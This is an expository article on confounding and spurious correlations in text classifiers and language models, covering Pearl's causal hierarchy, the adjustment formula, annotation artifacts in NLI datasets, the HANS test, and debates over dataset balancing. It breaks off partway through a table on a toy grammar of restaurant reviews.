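# Confounding in language models trained on observational text: telling what a model uses from what merely correlates

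## Correlation, causation and confounding in text data

Confounding distorts a comparison of two groups when a third variable, the confounder, influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. This makes the two correlate even if neither affects the other. In *Machine Learning*, Cho (2025) gives the example of someone who watches only a car's dashboard, notices that the turn indicator and the steering wheel move together, and may conclude that one causes the other to move. The confounder is the driver's intention to turn, which the dashboard doesn't show.

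Language models and text classifiers face this problem because they learn from observational text. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and a text classifier learns to attach a label, such as "positive" to a film review. Observational text is collected as people happened to write it, with no feature assigned at random, so no one randomized which reviews would mention Steven Spielberg. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) fitted a simple classifier to film reviews. It gave "spielberg" a large positive weight and gave the name of the martial-arts actor Seagal a more negative weight than "failure".

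In a task like this, the praise in a review is the target feature, the property that the output is meant to depend on. The director's name is a spurious feature: it predicts the label in the training data but should not settle it. (Researchers disagree about where to draw that line. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, contrast "Titanic", which shares only a common cause with the sentiment of a review, with "not", which changes it.)

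### Three kinds of question

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions about data into three kinds.

Questions of association are about which things occur together. Shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, and a shop can see this in its receipts. Such questions concern P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x is observed. For film reviews, one such question is how often a review that names Spielberg is positive.

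An intervention sets a variable X to a value x from outside, written do(X = x). The probability of an outcome y under that intervention is P(y | do(x)). Old receipts alone cannot show how sales would change if a shop doubled its price, because customers may have been reacting to other circumstances at the time of earlier price rises. For reviews, the equivalent question is whether the share of positive reviews would go up if a website made every reviewer mention Spielberg.

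Counterfactual questions concern a single case whose outcome is already known. Pearl gives the example of Joe, who spent two years at college and earns a certain salary, and asks what he would earn had he finished. The notation is P(Y_x = y | X = x′, Y = y′), the probability of y had X been x, in a case where x′ and y′ actually occurred. The equivalent for text is to ask whether a particular positive review that names Spielberg would still have been positive without the name.

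A causal model that can be used to answer counterfactual questions can also be used to answer questions about interventions and associations, but the reverse is not true. Passive observation does not reveal the effect of an intervention, in Pearl's phrase, "regardless of how big the data". Ordinary training captures only associations. Cho acknowledges that this is true of every method in his course except perhaps reinforcement learning, where a system acts and receives rewards. Pearl adds that a more sophisticated training objective does not remove the limitation if it still only optimises some property of the observed data.

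### The adjustment formula

Under certain assumptions, one can compute the effect of an intervention from observational data. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, explain these assumptions using the example of an online forum whose users can show a male or a female icon beside their posts. The managers want to know whether the female icon causes a post to get fewer likes.

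Let X be 1 for a female icon and 0 for a male one, and let Y be the number of likes. Write Y(1) for the likes a post would get with the female icon and Y(0) for the likes the same post would get with the male one. The average treatment effect is the mean difference between the two:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

E stands for the average over all posts. We can't observe both numbers for any post, because each was published with only one icon. The managers can instead compute a different quantity, E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0], which is the difference in averages between two groups of posts. Suppose the default icon is male, only experienced users change it, and experienced users write more popular posts. Posts with the female icon will then get more likes even if no reader looks at the icon. Experience is the confounder, denoted Z.

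Inferring the causal quantity from the computable one requires three assumptions. They are called identification assumptions because, without them, no amount of data can determine the causal quantity.

Conditional ignorability requires the icon to be statistically independent of Y(1) and Y(0) among posts with the same Z. In practice, the managers must have recorded every confounder. Assigning icons by coin toss would guarantee this independence.

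Positivity, or overlap, requires that both icons can occur at every value of Z (0 < P(X = 1 | Z = z) < 1). The forum story, taken literally, violates this condition. If only experienced users change the default icon, no newcomer's post has a female icon, so the data give no basis for estimating how many likes such a post would get.

Consistency requires that a post that actually has icon a receives exactly Y(a) likes. This fails if "female icon" covers a red version and a blue version with different effects and nobody recorded the colour, or if one user's icon changes the likes on another user's posts. Assigning icons by coin toss does not fix either problem.

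Given all three, the derivation takes three steps. First, split the average over the values of Z:

E[Y(a)] = Σ_z E[Y(a) | Z = z] · P(Z = z)

Next, by conditional ignorability, posts that actually have icon a are representative of all posts with the same Z, so one may look at those alone:

E[Y(a)] = Σ_z E[Y(a) | X = a, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

Positivity guarantees that such posts exist at every z. Last, by consistency, their Y(a) is simply the number of likes they got:

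E[Y(a)] = Σ_z E[Y | X = a, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

Every term on the right is observable. This is the adjustment formula, which Pearl writes for probabilities as P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z). We compare users within each level of the confounder, then average the results, weighting each level by how common it is overall. The naive group average uses the same inner terms but weights them by P(z | X = a), the mix of users who have that icon, and the confounding comes entirely from this difference in weights.

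The formula is reliable only if Z is well chosen, and the data give little help with that choice. Pearl shows that no pattern in the three variables could contradict the assumptions that Z influences both X and Y and that X may influence Y. Adjusting for every available variable is not safe either. In Cho's counterexample, either a burglar or an earthquake can set off a house alarm. The two are unrelated, but among the nights when the alarm rang, an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. Similarly, if an editor picked reviews for a corpus because they were either funny or full of praise, the selection would produce a negative link between humour and praise.

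### Causes in the data

Feder, Keith and colleagues illustrate the problem in text classification with an example about hospital records. A medical research centre pools patient narratives from several hospitals and trains a classifier to detect a diagnosis. The hospitals differ in how often they see the condition, because of location or speciality, and in how their staff write. For example, one hospital may open every narrative with the same boilerplate. The classifier is less accurate on records from a hospital outside the training set, and on inspection it turns out to put significant weight on features such as formatting markers.

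One causal question is why the marker and the diagnosis go together in the world. The hospital influences both, and neither causes the other. If the same patient with the same illness had gone to the other hospital, the narrative would look different but the diagnosis would be the same. Within any single hospital, the marker does not help tell patients apart.

Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, used a corpus of 4,405 social-history passages from clinical notes. Of these, 2,528 are about chronic-pain patients at the University of Washington, and 1,877 come from the discharge notes of intensive-care patients in the MIMIC-III database. Drug abuse is documented in 41.1% of the Washington passages and 19.8% of the others. Passages containing a stock phrase that only Washington staff type would therefore be labeled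 positive about twice as often as passages without it, even if the phrase has nothing to do with drugs. Ding and colleagues think the gap probably comes from how the two sites sampled their notes and not from how common drug abuse is at either place. If so, a classifier that uses the phrase has learned an artifact of how the corpus was assembled. The phrase would still improve its accuracy on new notes sampled the same way, so ordinary test scores would not reveal the problem.

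### Causes in the model

The other causal question is whether the classifier's output depends on the marker. A trained model relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes its output. The cause is still a property of the text, but the outcome is now the model's output, and the answer can differ from the answer to the question about the world.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, illustrate the difference between what correlates with a label and what a model uses with MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high in pairs with the word "never" as in pairs without it. This association in the dataset does not show whether BERT, a language model they trained on those pairs, uses the word. BERT relied on features tied to the contradiction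 label that RoBERTa, a closely related model trained on the same data, did not use. A model's errors are suggestive but not conclusive. If a model answers "contradiction" unusually often on pairs that contain the cue but have a different correct label, something else in those sentences could still cause the excess, as Ravuru and Srivastava note.

The obvious test is to feed the model texts with and without the feature and subtract the average outputs. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, explain why this goes wrong. Their example is a sentiment classifier for news articles and the guess that positive adjectives drive its decisions. Writers choose their adjectives partly according to which politician they are writing about, so articles with and without positive adjectives also differ in their politicians, and the subtraction mixes the two. The quantity one wants is the causal concept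 effect, where a concept is any property of a text that a person could describe, such as topic or politeness. In its simplest form it is

E[f(text) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(text) | do(C = 0)]

where f is the model's output and C records whether the concept is present. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) introduced it after noticing that explanations of classifiers go astray when concepts such as cars and roads keep turning up together.

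Suppose a sentiment model ignores names and outputs 0.9 for every review that contains praise and 0.1 for every review that does not. Suppose 80% of the reviews that name Spielberg contain praise, compared with 40% of other reviews.

| | Reviews naming Spielberg | Other reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Share with praise | 80% | 40% |
| Output if there is praise | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Output if there is none | 0.1 | 0.1 |
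| Average output | 0.74 | 0.42 |

The averages are 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. The gap is 0.32, and the name's effect on this model is zero. The target feature has become the confounder. (Strictly, the common cause is the film: who directed it decides whether the name comes up, and how good it is decides how much praise there is. Praise is the route by which that common cause reaches the output, so holding praise fixed is enough to close it.)

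The gap equals the effect of praise on the output, 0.8, times the difference in how often praise occurs, 0.4, which gives 0.32. A better model, with outputs of 1 and 0, would produce a gap of 0.40. On this test, then, a model that follows the target feature more faithfully will seem to depend more on the name.

Adjusting for praise corrects the estimate. The model outputs 0.9 for reviews with praise and 0.1 for reviews without it, whether or not the name appears. The difference between reviews with and without the name is therefore zero in both groups, so the weighted average is zero whatever the weights.

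Confounding can also hide a model's reliance on a feature. Suppose a second model behaves like the first but adds 0.08 whenever a certain actor's name appears, and that 30% of the reviews naming him contain praise, against 40% of the rest. Reviews with his name average 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.18 = 0.42, and the rest average 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.42, so the naive comparison shows no difference even though the model uses the name.

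If the correlation in the Spielberg example were perfect, every review that named him would contain praise and no other review would. Positivity would fail because no review would have praise without the name or the name without praise, and the adjustment formula would require averages over empty sets. A model that responds only to praise and a model that responds only to the name would give the same output on every review in the collection, and collecting more reviews of the same kind would not distinguish them.

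Stratifying by praise was enough in the first example only because the model responded to nothing else. If the model also gave longer reviews a slightly higher score, and reviews naming Spielberg tended to be long, a gap would remain within both groups. Any other feature that affects the output and is correlated with the feature under test confounds the comparison in the same way. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) deliberately created this kind of confounding in *RATE*. They added typos only to film reviews that begin with a vowel, then scored the reviews with a reward model, which rates texts as a stand-in for human preferences. The scores should hardly depend on a review's first letter, but the comparison of averages found a penalty for starting with a vowel, and the penalty grew as they added more typos. In another experiment, they resampled reviews so that long ones were increasingly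 often positive. The apparent effect of length on a sentiment classifier's output changed with the sample even though the classifier stayed the same, so the estimate depended on the data as well as the model.

### Rerunning the model

Despite these difficulties, a trained model is easier to study in one important way. It can process the original text and then an altered one, with the same weights and no memory of the first run. If it picks its words at random, one can fix the random numbers or compare the probabilities it assigns. Pearl points out that nobody can re-run an experiment on patients who have already taken a drug to see how they would have fared without it. Nor can anyone re-run the writing of a historical document, which its author wrote under one set of circumstances. Feder, Keith and colleagues note that the causal system under study here is the predictor itself, so counterfactual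 predictions, normally out of reach, may be possible to compute. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) accordingly places on Pearl's counterfactual level the question of whether a given run's output would have differed with another prompt.

Rerunning the model on altered text also makes the adjustment formula's assumptions easier to satisfy. The researcher chooses the alteration, so no hidden variable affects that choice, and ignorability holds by design as long as nothing else in the text changes. Positivity no longer depends on what people happened to write. The two models that agreed on every review in the perfectly correlated collection disagree on a sentence such as "Spielberg's new film is dull", to which one gives 0.1 and the other 0.9. Rerunning doesn't answer the question about the world, though. Deleting the formatting marker from a patient record can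 show whether a classifier relies on it, but not why the marker and the diagnosis occurred together.

Consistency is the assumption that remains troublesome, because it is often unclear how a text should be altered. In principle, the altered text should be the counterfactual, meaning the text as it would have been if one property had differed and everything not caused by that property had stayed the same. Deleting a word rarely achieves that. Feder, Oved and colleagues note that a classifier could probably still identify the politician an article is about after the name is deleted. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) raises the same concern about large language models, which may infer a person's race from their name when the race is removed from a question. Replacing one stated race with another carries less of that risk, since the model then has an explicit value to use. Using a language model to alter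 the text can introduce unintended changes. In the vowel experiment, the model that Reber and colleagues used as a rewriter also corrected typos without being instructed to.

Even a skilled, careful editor can be unsure how to turn an American text into a British one. "Colors" must become "colours", but Feder, Keith and colleagues ask whether "congress" should also become "parliament". It should if we treat a text's topic as an effect of where its author lives, and otherwise it should stay. A model can process either version, but choosing between them requires an assumption about how the text came to be written.

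## Correlations found in datasets and errors found in models

Much of the early evidence about what language models use comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task behind the MNLI sentence pairs. Each pair consists of a premise followed by a hypothesis and is labeled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". One premise in SNLI, a dataset from Stanford, describes a woman selling bamboo sticks while talking to two men on a loading dock. It entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock" and contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". The hypothesis that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family is neutral.

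SNLI has about 550,000 such pairs, and its successor MNLI has about 425,000. For both, crowdworkers received a premise and wrote three hypotheses for it, one per label. Since each premise came with all three labels, the premise alone should be almost no help in predicting the label. The hypothesis alone may well help, because its writer knew the label before choosing the words.

### Classifiers without the premise

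Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the words and adjacent word pairs in each hypothesis, without the premise. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two parts of MNLI's test set. Always guessing the most common label is right about 35% of the time, and the classifier should have done no better than that if labels could be worked out only by comparing the premise with the hypothesis.

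The researchers call the patterns behind these scores annotation artifacts, and they trace them to habits that let crowdworkers write quickly. The easiest way to contradict a caption is to negate it, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of contradiction. This probably explains the association between "never" and contradiction in MNLI. Workers often added a purpose or a cause to make a hypothesis neutral. They replaced "dog" with "animal", or an exact number with "some", to make one entailed. The instructions may have encouraged this. For a scene of two dogs running through a field, SNLI's guidelines gave an entailed example containing "animals outdoors" and a neutral one containing "to catch a stick". Sentence length was also a clue. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis had nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer. Even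 the most telling words were fairly rare, so no single word accounted for most of the performance.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets with a neural network. The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, scoring 69.0% against 34.3% on SNLI. They counted 52 uses of "Nobody" in SNLI hypotheses, all of them in contradictions. "Sleeping" also tended to indicate a contradiction, apparently because most captions describe activities that a sleeping person can't be doing.

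Some cues in other datasets didn't come from crowdworkers' habits. FN+ was built by automatically swapping words for supposed paraphrases, and bad swaps often produced ungrammatical sentences. In a sample of hypotheses that the network correctly labelled "entailed", 88% were grammatical, against 20% of those it correctly labelled "not entailed". In SPR, hypotheses state that someone or something in the premise was, for example, sentient. The network could often predict that experts are sentient and a campaign is not. Poliak and colleagues put this in a different category because it is knowledge about the world, not an accident of how the dataset was built. A high hypothesis-only score therefore doesn't always mean that a dataset is faulty.

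Replacing the crowdworkers with language models does not remove the artifacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on data written by three large language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did much better on another model's sentences than on SNLI, so the models' writing may share some patterns.

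Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets in two to find out whether full NLI systems, which read both sentences, also use the artifacts found in the data. They called an example easy if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard otherwise. The best of three NLI systems scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On MNLI the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%.

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that natural language inference systems "rely heavily on annotation artifacts". The gap in accuracy between easy and hard examples suggests this, but besides lacking a cue, hard examples may also require more difficult reasoning or have labels that people disagree about. Either would lower the accuracy of a system that ignored artifacts completely. Filtering the data doesn't solve the problem of artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction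 that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed examples, so it becomes a cue for those labels instead.

### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, started with three simple rules that a model might have learned, then wrote examples on which each rule gives the wrong answer. Their test set is called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems).

| Heuristic | The premise is taken to entail... | Premise and hypothesis where this fails |
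|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis built from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken stretch of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. |

Each rule is a special case of the one above it, and all three work well on MNLI. Among the training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 have the label "entailment" and 261 do not. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence rule, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent rule. The exceptions may do little to stop a model from learning the overlap rule. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could learn to label those pairs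 as contradictions and apply the rule to everything else.

To build HANS, McCoy and colleagues generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 30 templates. In half of the templates, the premise entails the hypothesis. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a model could not get the answer from the implausibility of a sentence like "The book read the student". They tested BERT and three older systems, all trained on MNLI. HANS has only two labels, so they counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment".

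BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, it scored 95%, 99% and 98% for the three heuristics when the answer was "entailment", but only 16%, 4% and 16% when the answer was "non-entailment", where guessing would give 50%. The older systems scored between 1% and 11% on the non-entailment cases. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS, with nearly equal accuracy on the two labels, and three linguists averaged 97%.

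Results like these are often described as shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it. A rule that fails on both kinds of test data is ordinary overfitting, and the intended rule works on both. In the paper's toy example, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. All the training stars were at the top right or bottom left, and all the moons were in the other two corners. The network classified them by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. As with the perfectly correlated film reviews, more pictures of the same kind would not have helped. Geirhos and colleagues argue that large real datasets have similar biases.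 For example, most photographs of cows show grass.

### Other explanations for the errors

McCoy and colleagues say the behaviour they observed is consistent with the three heuristics. Later work sometimes makes a stronger claim. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) takes poor performance on HANS to mean that a model is probably using the heuristics.

HANS pairs differ from MNLI pairs in several ways besides complete word overlap. They come from templates, and some have a structure that also confuses human readers. Their hypotheses are short and contain no negation or purpose clause. Gururangan and colleagues found that about half of SNLI hypotheses with five tokens or fewer were entailments, and that length was also informative in MNLI, though less so. A model that ignored the premise and used only the hypothesis's length and wording could therefore answer "entailment"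 on nearly all of HANS. So could a model that defaulted to "entailment" on unfamiliar sentences. Either would score close to 100% on one half of the test and close to zero on the other, just as a model using word overlap would.

The results for individual templates are more informative than the averages. Word overlap is complete in every HANS pair, so a model that relied only on overlap would get every non-entailment template wrong. BERT scored 0% when the subject and object changed places ("The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge"). But it scored 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and about 50% on clauses introduced by words such as "if", so something besides overlap was affecting its answers. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model may adopt a general rule with exceptions, but the scores do not show what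 those exceptions depend on.

They also retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples built like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of the original training set. BERT then scored 100% on HANS, so its earlier errors were not due to an inability to represent the difference. The new examples, however, changed the relation between the label and many features, including sentence structure. In a further experiment, the researchers left out passive sentences whose hypothesis was entailed, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" followed by "The tourists supported the authors". BERT had handled these perfectly before the retraining and now got all of them wrong. It had probably learned from the remaining passives that a passive premise means "non-entailment". (One way to narrow down the explanations is to compare HANS with naturally written pairs that have just as much overlap.)

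### Results for current models

Large language models fail HANS less completely than BERT did, but models trained specifically on MNLI still do badly where overlap is misleading. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, retrained BERT and also tested GPT-4o by prompting it with the question. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned two mid-sized models on a small part of MNLI. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a score for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, prompted with a few worked examples.

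| Model | Source | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | Min and colleagues | 84% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Gao and colleagues | 92.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | Gao and colleagues | 92.8% | 72.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B, prompted | *Fine-Grained Analysis* | not given | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | Min and colleagues | 91% | 82% |

The overall HANS scores combine very different results on entailment and non-entailment cases. The fine-tuned Llama model was right on 99.9% of the entailment cases and 39.2% of the others, and Qwen on 99.2% and 45.1%. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT again, and it still scored only 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three kinds of non-entailment. Prompting alone can't explain GPT-4o's better result, since GPT-4o also differs from the other models in size and training. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu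 and colleagues (2024) found that Llama and Mistral models without further training did poorly on HANS and MNLI when given no examples, and far better with even one.

A higher HANS score does not always mean better inference. When Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning along with the text, its HANS accuracy rose from 82% to 87%, but its MNLI accuracy fell from 91% to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between the sentences and made the model more likely to answer "non-entailment", which is the answer models tend to miss on HANS.

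Extended reasoning helps on a related test. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) examines sentences with clauses nested inside one another, where a model might guess from plausibility instead of following the grammar. On hard questions about very complex sentences with implausible content, Anthropic's Claude scored 15.6% when it answered directly and 60.8% when it reasoned first. With plausible content, its score rose from 18.0% to 58.8%.

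The most recent results come from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, who deleted all the nouns from NLI examples and gave what was left to eight large language models, among them DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

Without nouns, the seven models that answered directly kept between 36% and 70% of their advantage on MNLI. OLMo 3 32B, for example, scored about 72%, compared with 89.3% normally. The same seven kept only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers had to write hypotheses that fooled existing models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept similar amounts on both datasets (43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI), though on a smaller sample.

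Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found little sign that these results came from the models having memorised MNLI, which has been online for years. The models' performance held up no better on examples whose premises appeared in a public collection of training text than on the rest. The researchers also collected new premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, too late for any of the models to have trained on it. Two other language models wrote hypotheses for these premises, some in the style of MNLI and some under instructions to avoid its best-known cues, and volunteers checked the labels. Without nouns, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style examples (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). When the researchers instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never", the seven models they tested did better on the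 cue-free examples.

This is good evidence that the cues in MNLI-style text are enough for a partial score, but weaker evidence about what the models use when the sentences are intact. With nothing removed, the eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the cue-free examples, so they can draw these inferences without the usual cues. They may do the same on ordinary MNLI examples and use the cues only when the nouns are missing.

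A model can also withstand missing text by using prior knowledge. On yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, the models Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested kept 64% to 89% of their advantage when the whole evidence passage was removed. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the models were probably relying on prior knowledge of biomedicine.

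The two sets of new examples also differ in more than their cues, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge. For instance, the cue-free hypotheses are longer. If they also contain more nouns and verbs, scores on them would fall more when nouns are removed and less when only nouns and verbs are kept, which is the pattern the researchers found. Comparing examples within the MNLI-style set avoids that difference in style. In that set, removing nouns lowered scores 11 to 28 points less on examples that a hypothesis-only classifier got right than on the others. But nobody assigned the cues at random there either, so the two groups may still differ in other ways.

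## When is a correlation between words and labels spurious?

Researchers call very different kinds of correlation spurious. In film reviews, both "Spielberg" and "amazing" predict praise, but a sentiment classifier that ignored "amazing" would miss evidence that human readers use. In natural language inference, "not" predicts contradiction partly because crowdworkers tended to use it when writing contradictions, and partly because negating a true sentence contradicts it.

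### Competency problems

The strictest answer comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*: in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a label and a single simple feature, such as a word, is spurious. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries any information about the label. With k labels, this means that

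P(y | xᵢ) = 1/k

for every label y and every feature xᵢ.

Gardner and colleagues accept that a review containing "amazing" is probably positive, but they think this reflects how reviewers happen to use the word most often. A competent speaker knows that the word also appears in sarcastic and negated sentences, and works out the sentiment from how the words combine. The correlation is useful for sorting reviews, but a dataset meant to measure understanding has to exclude it, because otherwise a system can score well without combining words at all.

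They also explain why real datasets depart from this ideal. Suppose someone collects reviews from an unbiased pool, in which exactly half of the reviews with "amazing" are positive. Whenever a negative review with the word comes up, the collector discards it with probability r and draws again. All the positive reviews with "amazing" survive, but only a share 1 − r of the negative ones, so in the finished dataset

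P(positive | "amazing") = ½ / (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.5, two thirds of the reviews with "amazing" are positive. Collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't help, because the expected share stays at 1/(2 − r) and only the random variation around it shrinks. A larger dataset therefore has more statistically detectable artifacts. Gardner and colleagues use the rejection procedure as a rough model of how habit, priming and social bias affect a dataset, and don't think crowdworkers literally reject examples this way. Hiring more writers helps if their biases differ and cancel out, but writers who all read the same instructions will share some biases.

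The accompanying test compares p̂, the share of a word's occurrences that go with a given label, with p₀, the share one would expect if the word were uninformative:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs. SNLI has three labels, so p₀ is 1/3. Gardner and colleagues used a significance level of 0.01 and divided it by 28,000, the size of the vocabulary, to reduce chance findings. That puts the threshold for z at about 5. A word that occurs 100 times must appear with one label about 57% of the time to reach the threshold, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%.

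*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) reports that 2,368 of the SNLI training pairs containing "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 have another label, which gives a z-score of about 68. The test also flags words that look harmless. "For" and "to" have the two highest scores for the "neutral" label, probably because crowdworkers often added purpose clauses.

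To test whether these milder correlations affect a model, Gardner and colleagues trained ALBERT, a relative of BERT, on SNLI and then gave it one-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. No other words were present to confound the comparison. But a one-word input is unlike anything in the training data, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that the model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

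Even this test's results have to be interpreted. Gardner and colleagues also applied it to sentences such as "We ate spaghetti with forks" and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", where a parser must decide whether the last phrase belongs to the verb or the noun. Some combinations of verb and preposition nearly always had the same answer, and the researchers did not count all of these as artifacts. For instance, a phrase starting with "of" after "have" almost always belongs to the noun, because modern English hardly allows anything else.

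### Balancing the data

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) uses a tiny training set to show why balancing the data until no single-word correlations are left may not be enough, even if every such correlation is spurious.

| Training text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label. A model could learn from these examples how "not" changes meaning. It could also memorise the four pairs, but then it would label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Context can reverse the meaning of a pair of words just as it can reverse the meaning of "amazing", so the argument for treating single words as spurious also applies to pairs and longer combinations. But balancing every combination up to the length of the longest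 text would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether balancing combinations up to some intermediate length would be useful.

They also doubt that complete balance is desirable, because people leave most of the context unstated and readers need defaults to fill it in. When asked who the president of the United States is, a person assumes the question is about the present, not about 2019 or a television series. A model that had learned no such associations would lack these defaults.

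Serrano and colleagues tried balancing on a large scale by weighting the SNLI training examples so that the three labels would count as equally as possible among the examples containing any given word. The average departure from equal shares fell from 0.057 to 0.040 across 3,866 words, but rose from 0.059 to 0.122 across 200 randomly chosen two-word sequences, which the weighting ignored. Models trained on the reweighted data were still more accurate on examples where a cue word had its usual label than on examples where it had another, although the statistical evidence for a gap was weaker than before. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the models may have relearned the single-word correlations through the two-word sequences.

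However, part of that gap may have nothing to do with cue words, because examples with an unusual label can be of lower quality. SNLI's premises describe photographs, which rarely show what anyone's favorite thing is, so a hypothesis containing "favorite" should nearly always be neutral. Serrano and colleagues point out that some of the exceptions may be worse examples.

Another way to balance a dataset is to have people make small changes to existing examples and relabel the results. Gardner and colleagues worked out that, under strong independence assumptions, the only practical way for these edits to remove single-word correlations is to change the label about half the time, whichever word they touch. In one set of edited yes/no questions, the median rate of label change across words was 0.43, and nearly all the correlations fell below the threshold. In a set of edited film reviews, every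 edit reversed the sentiment, and the correlations were about as common as before.

### Pizza and sushi

Gardner and colleagues treat "amazing" and "Spielberg" alike. Eisenstein (2022) disagrees in *Informativeness and Invariance*, using a toy grammar of restaurant reviews. Each sentence has a dish, a linking verb such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective, in that order. The correct sentiment depends only on the verb and adjective, but the grammar's first step chooses the dish and the sentiment together. A number α between −1 and 1 controls how strongly they correlate.

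| Dish and sentiment | Probability | α = 0.6 | α = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza, positive | (1 + α)/4 | 40% | 10% |
| Sushi, negative | (1 + α)/4 | 40% | 10% |
| Pizza, negative | (1 − α)/4 | 10% | 40% |
| Sushi, positive | (1 − α)/4 | 10% | 40% |

When α is 0.6, pizza appears in half of all reviews, and 0.4/0.5 = 80% of those are positive. But if someone changes "The pizza was delicious" to "The sushi was delicious", the review is still positive. The label is counterfactually invariant to the dish, meaning it stays the same when an intervention changes the dish.

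A predictor that answers "positive" for pizza and "negative" for sushi is right 80% of the time on these reviews. In a city where reviewers prefer sushi and α is −0.6, it is right 20% of the time. A predictor that uses the verb and the adjective is right every time on both sets of reviews.

Eisenstein expects real correlations of this kind to be fragile, because the frequency of a topic or an opinion changes from one collection of texts to another far more readily than the meaning of a word. This is only a tendency. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight, which don't affect each other but both follow the phase of the moon. The correlation between them is stable enough to be useful for prediction.

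The grammar also shows that a word can matter to the label without predicting it. This is true of negation if positive and negative reviews are equally common and reviewers use negation half the time in both.

| Sentence | Sentiment | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious | positive | 25% |
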